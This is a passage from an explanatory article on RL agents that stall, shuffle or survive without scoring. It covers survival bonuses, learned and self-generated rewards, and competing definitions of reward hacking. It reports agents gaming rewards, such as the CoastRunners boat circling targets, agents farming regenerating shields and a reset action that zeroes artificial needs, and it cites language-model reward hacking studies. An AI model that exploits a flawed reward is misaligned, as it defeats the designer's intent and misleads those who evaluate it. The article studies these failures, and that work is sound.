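Badia and colleagues report scores that fit this explanation. MuZero and NGU did much worse in Skiing than random play. A version of R2D2 scored −14,576 with its usual settings and −4,596, close to the human average, when they raised the discount factor γ to 0.9999. Using that value for every game made training very unstable. Agent57 therefore chooses among discount factors between 0.99 and 0.9999 as it learns, and in Skiing it soon settled on a high one. It still needed 78 billion frames to pass the human baseline, partly because returns vary more when distant rewards count for more.

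With a survival bonus, raising γ has the opposite effect, because it raises the stalling threshold. A designer therefore has to know why an agent is stalling before changing γ. A higher γ encourages stalling if the agent is collecting rewards as it plays, but discourages it if the agent is putting off a penalty.

In the game James Bond, prolonging play can also be the right strategy. One version of R2D2 learned to complete the game and scored about 30,000. Another version, which could choose its own discount factor, picked very high values and learned to delay the end of the game so it could collect more points. It scored about 140,000.

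### Chess programs in no hurry to win

Without discounting, an agent that is sure to win gains nothing by winning sooner, as in Kevin Murphy's corridor example. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns by playing against itself, trains on the results of its games, and a win counts the same after 40 moves as after 200. In a position where nearly every move wins, the program rates those moves almost equally, so small errors in its estimates can decide which one it plays.

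In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reports that Leela outplayed Stockfish, another leading chess program, in the middle of the game. But in winning endgames it gave away pieces for nothing, and it played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Aimless moves don't endanger a win until the limit is close, when they risk turning it into a draw. Rating quick and slow wins equally is enough to explain Leela's behaviour, though the user joked that it seemed to be torturing its opponent.

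This is one user's impression, but the developers knew about the habit and called it "shuffling". Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped the search could use it to take shorter routes to a win. They also planned to use it in Leela's self-play training games, so that later networks would learn to avoid shuffling without its help. They gave no figures on how well it worked.

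Leela Chess Zero's documentation, *Engine parameters*, shows how small the adjustment is. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. By default, it considers the predicted length of the game only when the rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and then adds a bonus of at most about 0.03 to moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. If draws are rare, the maximum bonus is worth about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, so the program will give up very little safety to finish sooner.

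Discounting also favours early wins and late losses, but it applies throughout the game and can have a large effect, as in the choice between attacking and hiding. Leela's bonus applies only when the result is nearly settled. The bonus also makes the program stall in lost positions, which is sensible in chess because the opponent may still make a mistake.

### Why training leaves idleness in place

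Reinforcement learning tries out alternatives, so one might expect it to get rid of idle play in the end. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five things that have to happen for training to remove an unwanted behaviour directly:

1. Training includes situations in which the behaviour could occur.
2. The agent sometimes does something else in those situations.
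3. Doing something else changes the reward.
4. The algorithm turns that change in reward into a change in the policy.
5. The new policy carries over to other situations.

If any of these fails, the behaviour can survive. Brown and colleagues were considering language models, but they stress that ordinary flaws in training are enough to cause such a failure, so their analysis is useful for games too.

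Sometimes an agent sits idle because it rarely tries the action that starts play. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many Atari games wait for the player to press a button, usually fire, at the start or after losing a life. An agent can go a long time without pressing it, and the stored experience it learns from fills up with steps on which nothing happened. They suspect that the problem gets worse when the agent can choose from all 18 of the console's actions instead of the few that matter in the game. This looks the same as refusing to serve in Tennis, but the agent may have nothing to lose by playing. In Breakout, for example, it would gain points as soon as it launched the ball and hit a brick.

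In Tennis, an agent that explores at random will occasionally serve by accident. It then usually loses the point, so its reward falls and training makes serving even rarer. The StarCraft II agents trained on wins and losses, by contrast, constantly tried other actions, but an agent that trained a few soldiers and then lost received the same −1 as one that had built nothing. Brown and colleagues note that a change in behaviour is less likely to affect a coarse reward. When the reward comes only at the end of a long game, it is also harder to determine which actions led to it.

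Chess agents keep shuffling their pieces in winning positions because a direct win earns no more reward than a slow one. Predicting game length lets the search favor the quicker win. In Pitfall, a novelty reward leads the agent to explore more, and the agent earns it long before finding any treasure.

Some algorithms limit how much one batch of games can change the policy, to keep training stable. Brown and colleagues point out that a rare success then has little effect, however large its reward. If an agent new to tennis wins one in ten of its accidental serves, the nine losses also push its policy away from serving.

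Finally, what the agent learns in one situation may not transfer to another. In tennis, players serve alternately from the right and left sides of the court. Suppose an agent has learned to win 90 per cent of the points it serves from the right but only 10 per cent of those from the left. It gains 0.8 on average on the first serve, from the right. It would lose 0.8 on average on the next, from the left, and the serve after that would at best make up the loss. With any discounting, the agent does better to stop after one point.

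## When the reward is learned or generated by the agent

In the cases so far, a designer wrote the reward or took it from the rules of the game. Other agents train on a reward that a second program estimates from people's judgements or from recordings of an expert. Some agents generate a reward themselves, for example from their errors in predicting what happens next. Both kinds of reward can favour survival even though nobody included a survival bonus.

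### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each clip one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called a reward predictor learned from these choices to assign a reward to every step, and the agent trained on those rewards.

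The method assumes that people usually choose the clip with more reward in it. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 for the first clip gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made.

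Normally the comparisons continue throughout training, so they cover new kinds of play as the agent improves. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

A program stood in for the people and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain this result. The agent also had no direct signal that a game had ended. Christiano and colleagues explain that the predictor had captured only part of the reward, since the situations an agent encounters change as it learns. An untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point, so clips of its play often show the ball passing its own paddle but rarely the opponent's. The predictor probably learned that missing the ball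 is bad, but not that winning a point is good.

The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons as the agent trained. Later clips include longer rallies and some winning shots, so the predictor can learn the missing part of the reward. With only 3,300 comparisons collected this way, Pong agents came close to the performance of those trained on the real score.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the same remedy differently, by freezing reward predictors from successful training runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. Their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. They found such lasting exploitation only when the predictor was frozen.

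But continuing feedback isn't always enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the agent's play with a reference policy's throughout training. In one small test environment, the reference policy nearly always won the early comparisons. The standard training method then assigned high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped exploring alternatives that might have been better. The paper's method mostly avoids this by lowering predicted rewards where they disagree with the comparisons, instead of raising others.

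Comparisons also can't determine the overall level of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them doesn't change. But if the training algorithm receives a signal when a game ends, the extra 1 rewards the agent for surviving longer. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in Atari by hiding the ends of episodes, which made play look like one continuous game.

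### Rewards for being close to the goal

People may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next. A viewer might prefer a clip in which the agent approaches a key, even though it hasn't reached the key yet. The predictor is trained on that choice using only what is in the clip, so it learns to reward the agent for being near the key.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state example. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, and the step just before it gives −1. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a starting area, where it stays for 100 steps on average before it can try again. A full cycle takes 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

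Suppose the reward predictor wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to the step before the goal. The predicted reward then averages about 1.03 per step over the full cycle, but 5 per step for an agent that waits just short of the goal. That agent's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even a slight confusion between reward and future prospects has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

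Marklund and colleagues use this to explain an agent from the study by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, it climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because it could collect the predicted reward for being near the key indefinitely but could pick up the key only once. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues think the cause there was partly different, since the predictor also seemed to reward jumps that narrowly missed.

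The proof doesn't cover these games, but human feedback caused a similar problem in them. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The annotators meant to help, but their preferences left agents stuck repeating behaviour that made no progress.

### Imitating an expert

Another way to learn a reward is to start from recordings of an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator looks at a situation and the action taken in it, and estimates the probability *D* that they came from the expert. The agent receives a higher reward when its play looks more like the expert's. A common choice is

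*r* = −log(1 − *D*)

This is 0 when *D* is 0, about 0.69 when *D* is 0.5 and about 2.3 when *D* is 0.9. It is never negative, so in a task that ends on success it acts like a survival bonus, however badly the agent plays.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an expert that goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. The agent goes to the midpoint, returns to the start, and goes to the midpoint again before going to the goal.

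Moving from the start to the midpoint makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so the best estimate of *D* is 0.5. Moving from the midpoint to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so *D* is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so *D* is 0 for that step. The three rewards are therefore about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth

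- expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent gets a higher return by taking the detour than by copying the expert exactly. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so the detour still has the higher return.

Further training of the discriminator can correct this only if it greatly increases the reward for the final step. If the agent goes back and forth forever, only the expert ever takes that step, so its *D* should approach 1 and its reward should grow. From the midpoint, however, looping forever earns 0.69 on every other step, which is worth about 34.5. For finishing to be worth more, *D* would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

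Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) point out in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that, in practice, programs limit how large this reward can get. They also work out a more general case, in which the discriminator gives a fixed reward for each expert action and 0 for anything else. Just before the goal, the agent can finish and collect the reward once, or keep alternating between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating is worth γ/(1 − γ²) times the reward, which is more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 50 times as much.

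The same bias can make imitation look more successful than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at *D* = 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is a large part of the task in Hopper, so a good score there is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

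### Rewarding what comes after the end

The problem arises because the usual methods count every step after the end of an episode as worth 0. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an artificial state that means "the episode is over" and continues forever. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If that reward is *r*ₑ per step, finishing brings an additional

γ*r*ₑ/(1 − γ)

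The discriminator learns to reward this state because an expert who completes the task reaches it and an agent that loops forever does not. In the three-place example, even *D* = 0.5 in this state would make it worth about 69, twice as much as looping forever.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations using a virtual reality headset and controller. The arm failed completely with the ordinary reward, despite 600 demonstrations, but quickly learned both tasks with the added state.

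Another solution is to use log *D* as the reward, which is never positive. Like a penalty per step, it encourages the agent to finish quickly, but also to fail quickly if failure ends the episode. Jena and colleagues compared these rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode early. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or stepping into lava. The table shows the trained agents' success rates as percentages.

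| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative: −log(1 − *D*) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never positive: log *D* | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned reward after the end | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign: log *D* − log(1 − *D*) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents trained on the never-negative reward almost never succeeded, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. The added state worked less well when an episode could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues suggest that this is because success and failure lead to the same state, so an agent that opens the wrong door can collect the reward meant for opening the right one.

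The reward that can be positive or negative did best. It is negative when a step looks unlike the expert's, so the wrong half of a loop cancels out what the agent gains from the right half. Each result comes from only three training runs, though, and Jena and colleagues used their own version of the added-state method with a different training algorithm. They also tested only tasks with a goal to reach. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent's play from the expert's, so in a task that requires survival the agent may learn to end the episode early.

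### Survival bias since 2025

Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025 and 2026. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) introduces a learned reward that is always between 0 and 1. If a task ends on success, such a reward gives the agent the same reason to delay finishing, unless the training method also assigns a value to the end of the episode.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) studies simulated drivers that learn from real traffic data. Earlier work had added 5 to the learned reward at every step to encourage survival. The paper points out that the effect of a fixed bonus depends on the discriminator. A weak discriminator is easier to fool and gives higher rewards, so drivers trained with it have more incentive to survive than those trained with a strong one. When two discriminators are compared using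 the same bonus, their drivers therefore have different incentives to survive. The paper replaces the fixed bonus with one that adapts to the discriminator.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned reward to improve robots already trained on demonstrations. The reward is positive for actions that match the demonstrations, negative for other actions in familiar situations, and zero in unfamiliar ones. A robot therefore gets no reward just for staying active. In some tasks, the robots trained for comparison instead received −1 on every step, which favored finishing quickly.

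*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that the way a program records the end of an episode can be enough to make an agent put survival ahead of its task. A robot policy learns from a human expert who stops it when it goes wrong. In one test, the researchers gave these interventions zero reward but treated each one as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. An early termination cuts off the rewards the policy could still have collected, so avoiding it became more important than doing the task. The researchers' solution was to treat each intervention as a truncation instead.

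### Curiosity and endless rallies

An agent can also generate its own reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without the game's score or any signal that an episode had ended. A neural network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. The agent therefore received more reward in situations that were new or hard to predict than in familiar ones.

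A squared prediction error is never negative, so using it as a reward with an ordinary end-of-episode signal would have given the agents a bonus for surviving. Without that signal, dying simply led to the start of a new game. The agents still avoided dying because they had seen the start of the game many times and could predict it well, so going back there earned little reward. In Breakout, the wall becomes more complicated as bricks disappear, while losing the last life restores the familiar complete wall. The agent therefore had a reason to keep the ball in play and break more bricks, which raised its score.

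With the better of two ways of representing the screen, the curious agents outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play because their curiosity reward had little to do with the score.

In Pong against the computer opponent, games kept getting longer after the agent's score had stopped improving. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximizing how many times the ball bounced rather than how many points it won. They also trained one agent to control both paddles. Its rallies grew longer until they broke the emulator, which began changing the background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions. This caused a sudden jump in the recorded length of the games.

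The agent had learned something in both cases, because keeping a rally going requires moving the paddle to the right place in time, and random play does this badly. But rally length in the two-paddle experiment measures how well the two sides cooperated, so it doesn't show whether the agent could beat an opponent. Both sides earned more curiosity reward by continuing, so neither had a reason to hit a shot that the other would miss. The agent could make its own task easier by returning the ball gently or along a familiar path.

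These rallies look much like those of the agent trained on early comparisons, but the causes are different. That agent's reward predictor had probably been trained on too few winning shots. The curious agent got no reward for winning, so it would have needed a different reward to start playing for points.

Small details of a self-generated reward can determine whether an agent gains by surviving. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) describes agents that learn a set of distinct skills without a score. A discriminator predicts which skill the agent is using, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right skill, minus the logarithm of the probability of guessing it by chance. With 50 skills and a probability of 0.5 for the right one, the reward is −0.69 + 3.91 = 3.22. Without the constant 3.91, the reward would never be positive, and an agent would do best to end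 the episode as soon as possible.

### When the agent can reward itself

Curiosity can also keep an agent occupied with something useless. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so changing channels remained rewarding. Agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television there, although some reached it consistently after enough training.

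Limiting the total reward an agent can give itself may not solve this. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested such a limit in grid worlds, including a version of DoorKey. The agent had artificial needs to see new things, pick up objects and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent received a reward whenever it reduced them. Over an episode, these rewards added up to the starting level of need, 0.75, minus the final level, so the agent could never earn more than 0.75 from them, however long it played.

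Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned to solve DoorKey in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Episodes with the action averaged 607 to 635 steps, close to the limit of 640.

The trained agents' long episodes came mainly from failing to learn the task, although the behaviour looks like choosing easy satisfaction over it. The reward did not favour that choice. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75, while the best routes to the goal that Metoyer checked were worth at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy used the reset action once or twice and then solved the task. The trained agents hadn't settled into pressing reset constantly. Their choices remained close to random, and in some settings they pressed it less often than random play would.

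In the same setting, agents with the reset action succeeded in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents trained only on the task. It is unclear why the reset action did so much harm. It satisfied the needs directly, which removed much of the reward for finding the key and opening the door, but that alone would leave the agent about as well off as one with no needs. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the action raised the success rate to 3 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20.

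## Which of these cases are reward hacking

The best-known example of reward hacking in a game is nearly the reverse of an agent that survives without scoring. In CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points by hitting targets. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect racing ability. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track instead of finishing the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

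An agent that never serves in Tennis also fails to do what its designer wanted, but it scores 0 out of a possible 24, so it has hardly exploited anything. Researchers' definitions of reward hacking differ on whether cases like this one count.

### Broad definitions

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that an objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but goes against the designer's intent. They attribute this to a wrong objective, which would lead to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They separately discuss agents that fail because they learn the right objective badly.

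*Specification gaming* is a closely related term. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification, in which they include the training environment, and not to the learning algorithm.

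The CoastRunners score was exploitable only because the targets reappeared and three of them stood close together. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way* that the reward and the environment must be examined together. They also describe a case in which stalling increased the reward. In a set of small StarCraft II battles, agents received a reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields of one faction, the Protoss, recover over time, so instead of killing these units when they could, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

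Both broad definitions cover the boat and the shields, but they fit the idle agents less well. A humanoid robot that stands still collects less than half as much reward as the best walking policies, so standing does not maximize the reward. Standing does earn a lot of reward without achieving the intended outcome, but neither definition specifies how much is enough to count as reward hacking.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified reward, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. The boat's behavior was reward gaming. Metoyer's reset action, which set an agent's artificial needs to zero, comes closer to an opportunity for reward tampering.

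### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Write *J*ₚ for a policy's expected return under the proxy and *J*ₜ for its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies *A* and *B* such that

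*J*ₚ(*B*) > *J*ₚ(*A*) and *J*ₜ(*B*) < *J*ₜ(*A*)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

In the game with a survival bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, endless stalling has a proxy return of 10. If the reward for winning is 1 and the designer cares only about winning, the pair is hackable, because switching from an immediate win to stalling raises the proxy return from 1 to 10. Raising the reward for winning to 20 makes a certain win the best policy under the proxy, but the pair is still hackable. An agent that attacks at once, wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses with no penalty has a proxy return of 8. Switching from that policy to endless stalling raises the proxy return to 10 and reduces the chance of winning from 40 per cent to zero.

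Hackability is hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not help. Even the score in Tennis is hackable if the designer wants the agent to win matches. An agent that wins one match in five and loses the rest heavily has a worse average score than one that never serves and so never wins.

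The definition therefore applies to pairs of rewards and reveals little about any particular agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to judge whether the policy that training produces is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict condition because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. That is a good reason to be careful with a proxy, but the condition does not help much in diagnosing an agent that has already finished training.

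### Doing worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track their goal in ordinary behaviour, which they represent by a *base policy*. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

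This definition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal and agents that are merely mediocre. The base policy is hard to choose. If it represents human players in CoastRunners, the score probably rises with progress around the course, and the circling boat races worse than they do, so its circling is reward hacking. If the base policy steers at random and never finishes, the true reward for finishing is always 0, and the definition does not apply because a correlation with a constant is undefined.

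Whether a survival reward leads to reward hacking can also depend on the base policy used for comparison. The Pong agent rewarded for keeping the ball between the paddles did better than random play, but much worse than the agent rewarded for getting the ball past the opponent. A judgment about a stalling agent under this definition therefore means little unless the base policy is stated.

### When the reward is right

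An agent can also get stuck at a local optimum even when its reward ranks the intended behaviour highest. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows how similar this can look to reward hacking. In a small grid world, an agent receives 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 on each step before that. Falling into a pit four steps away also ends the episode and normally gives a reward of -10. Jueng changed the pit's reward first to +5 and then to +20, and with each value the agent learned to jump into a pit in all ten training runs.

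With γ = 0.95, going to the goal is worth 6.38, and jumping into the pit is worth more than that only when the pit reward is above 7.774. With the pit at +5, jumping in is worth 4.0, so the agent had missed the better policy. Jumping into the nearby pit had ended its episodes before it found the goal. With the pit at +20, jumping in is worth 16.86, and the agent had found the best policy for a bad reward. Jueng at first misread the +5 case as reward hacking but now uses the term only for the +20 case.

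Under the formal definition, however, even the +5 reward is hackable. It ranks the pit above wandering forever, which is worth −2, while the original reward ranks wandering above the pit. Skalse and colleagues also point out that in many known examples of reward hacking, the behavior is not optimal for the proxy. It seems fairest to say that the +5 reward was flawed and made the pit attractive, but that the agent ended up there because it explored too little, since an agent that learned perfectly would stay in the pit only with the +20 reward.

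*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns another goal that happened to fit its training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use the term only when an agent in a new setting can still do the intended task but behaves as though it were pursuing something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully ran to the end and missed it.

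In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent receives 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen worlds without monsters and did not have this problem.

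The idle agents in the earlier sections failed in the same games they trained on, so goal misgeneralisation does not explain their failures. The closest case is the Pong agent with a reward learned from early comparisons, but there the reward predictor, rather than the agent, failed to generalise.

### Would a better learner do it more?

Computing the best policy, as Jueng did, is possible in a grid world but not in StarCraft II. A cruder method is to train a better learner on the same reward and see what changes. The argument for it goes like this:

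1. If the reward is at fault, the unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended behaviour, so a better learner should do more of it.
2. If exploration is at fault, the intended behaviour earns more, so a better learner should find it and give up the unwanted behaviour.
3. Improving the learner should therefore show which of the two is to blame.

Krakovna and colleagues support the first premise, noting that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards, with the largest networks between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and also measured the true reward. In five of the nine set-ups,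 the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

One of the abrupt changes was from acting to standing still. The agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all traffic, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only the larger, more capable networks found the more sophisticated policy, which was to stop on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake.

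In the other four set-ups, larger networks did no such harm. One of these used Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores by shooting enemies. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points, so their game scores rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, which let them collect the survival reward without flying.

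A reward may be flawed even if better learners do not behave worse, because its loophole may be too hard to find or may not have been found yet. If the proxy return rises while the true return falls as agents improve, the reward is very likely at fault, because an agent whose training had gone wrong would usually lose proxy return too.

Research on language models also gives the first premise some support. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model in each pair exploited flawed tasks between 32 and 170 per cent more often. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Letting a model reason for longer had only a weak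 effect on exploitation, and reduced it in some tasks.

### Better in what way?

The second premise is more doubtful, because a learner can be better in most respects and still explore badly. MuZero, for example, did well in most Atari games but scored zero in Tennis. The kind of improvement also matters. With another flawed Riverraid reward, which penalized jerky flying too little, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

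Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found that ability can hinder exploration. They adapted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. One, Boat Race, is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent receives a visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden reward, used only for evaluation, measures its progress around the track.

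Çağatan and Zhao trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and the hidden reward. Afterwards, all of them stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest had a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, compared with a maximum of around 50. A small bonus for varied output, a standard way to encourage exploration, did not help. In another of the grid worlds, the models kept taking an unsafe shortcut despite a longer memory of past moves, more precise credit for individual steps or prompts that encouraged exploration.

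The visible reward in Boat Race gave the models little reason to prefer stepping back and forth over completing laps, even though the case looks like reward hacking that better learning would not fix. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no training on the task, completed laps and collected a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. If the episodes were equally long, laps earned at least as much visible reward as stepping back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao therefore blame exploration. The trained models could already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so they settled on stepping back and forth before they had tried a lap. The visible reward was also at fault because it barely distinguished the two behaviors, though the argument assumes a single cause.

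Island Navigation, another of the grid worlds, has a correct reward. The agent loses 1 point per step until the episode ends, which happens when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. The smaller models learned to head for the water because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering. With 14 billion parameters, one of three training runs learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum. That agrees with the second premise, though one run in three is weak evidence.

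### The discount factor and the time limit

A more basic objection is that the argument considers only faults in the reward or the exploration, but the designer also chooses the discount factor and the time limit. In the earlier choice between attacking and hiding, an agent with γ = 0.99 does best to hide unless its chance of winning is above 49 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent, an agent that explores and learns perfectly will hide every time and never win, even though the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, just as the designer wants.

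The formal definition misses this case because it treats γ as part of the environment, shared by both rewards. If the proxy and the true reward are identical, the pair can never be hackable. The broad notion of specification gaming can include this case, but it risks being too broad. A designer also chooses the network size and the amount of random exploration, and if those belong to the specification, every failure to learn counts as gaming.

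One workable test is whether a design choice changes which policy has the highest return. The discount factor does, and so does a time limit that the algorithm treats as the end of the game. Together with the reward, they make up the agent's training objective. Network size and exploration only affect which policies training finds. The argument about better learners works if its first premise refers to this whole objective rather than just the reward.

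A designer may understand the goal and still knowingly accept a short-sighted objective, because a higher discount factor would make training unstable.

The table applies this test to the main cases. The middle column is partly a matter of judgement, since nobody has computed the best policies for these games.

| Case | What a perfect learner would do with the same objective | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
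| CoastRunners boat circling a lagoon | Keep circling, or find a richer loop | Yes |
| Pong rallies under a reward learned from early comparisons | Probably keep the rally going | Yes |
| Robot standing still for its survival bonus | Walk | No, though the bonus created the trap |
| Tennis agent that never serves | Serve and win | No |
| StarCraft II agent that hides its buildings | Beat the easy opponent | No |
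| StarCraft II agent that only mines | Train more workers, and perhaps never attack | Partly: the reward was flawed, but the agent did not maximize it |
| Slow skier with a low discount factor | Keep putting off the penalty | Only if the discount factor counts |
| Chess program shuffling in a won position | Win, sooner or later | No, because shuffling earns nothing extra |

### Three grades of learning

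Whether an agent is reward hacking is separate from whether it has learned to play. The circling boat was reward hacking, but it had learned to steer and time its turns. For agents that survive without scoring, it helps to distinguish three grades of learning, each measured against trivial baselines such as playing randomly or always choosing no-op.

At the lowest grade, training has changed the agent's behaviour but not its competence. An agent that stops serving in Tennis raises its score from about −24 to 0, but this takes no skill, since a program that never presses a button also scores 0.

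An agent is competent at surviving if it outlasts every trivial baseline by responding to what happens in the game. The long Pong rallies show this competence, because the agent has to put its paddle in the right place each time. In a game that waits for the player, an agent that always chooses no-op can last forever, so no survival time is long enough to demonstrate this competence.

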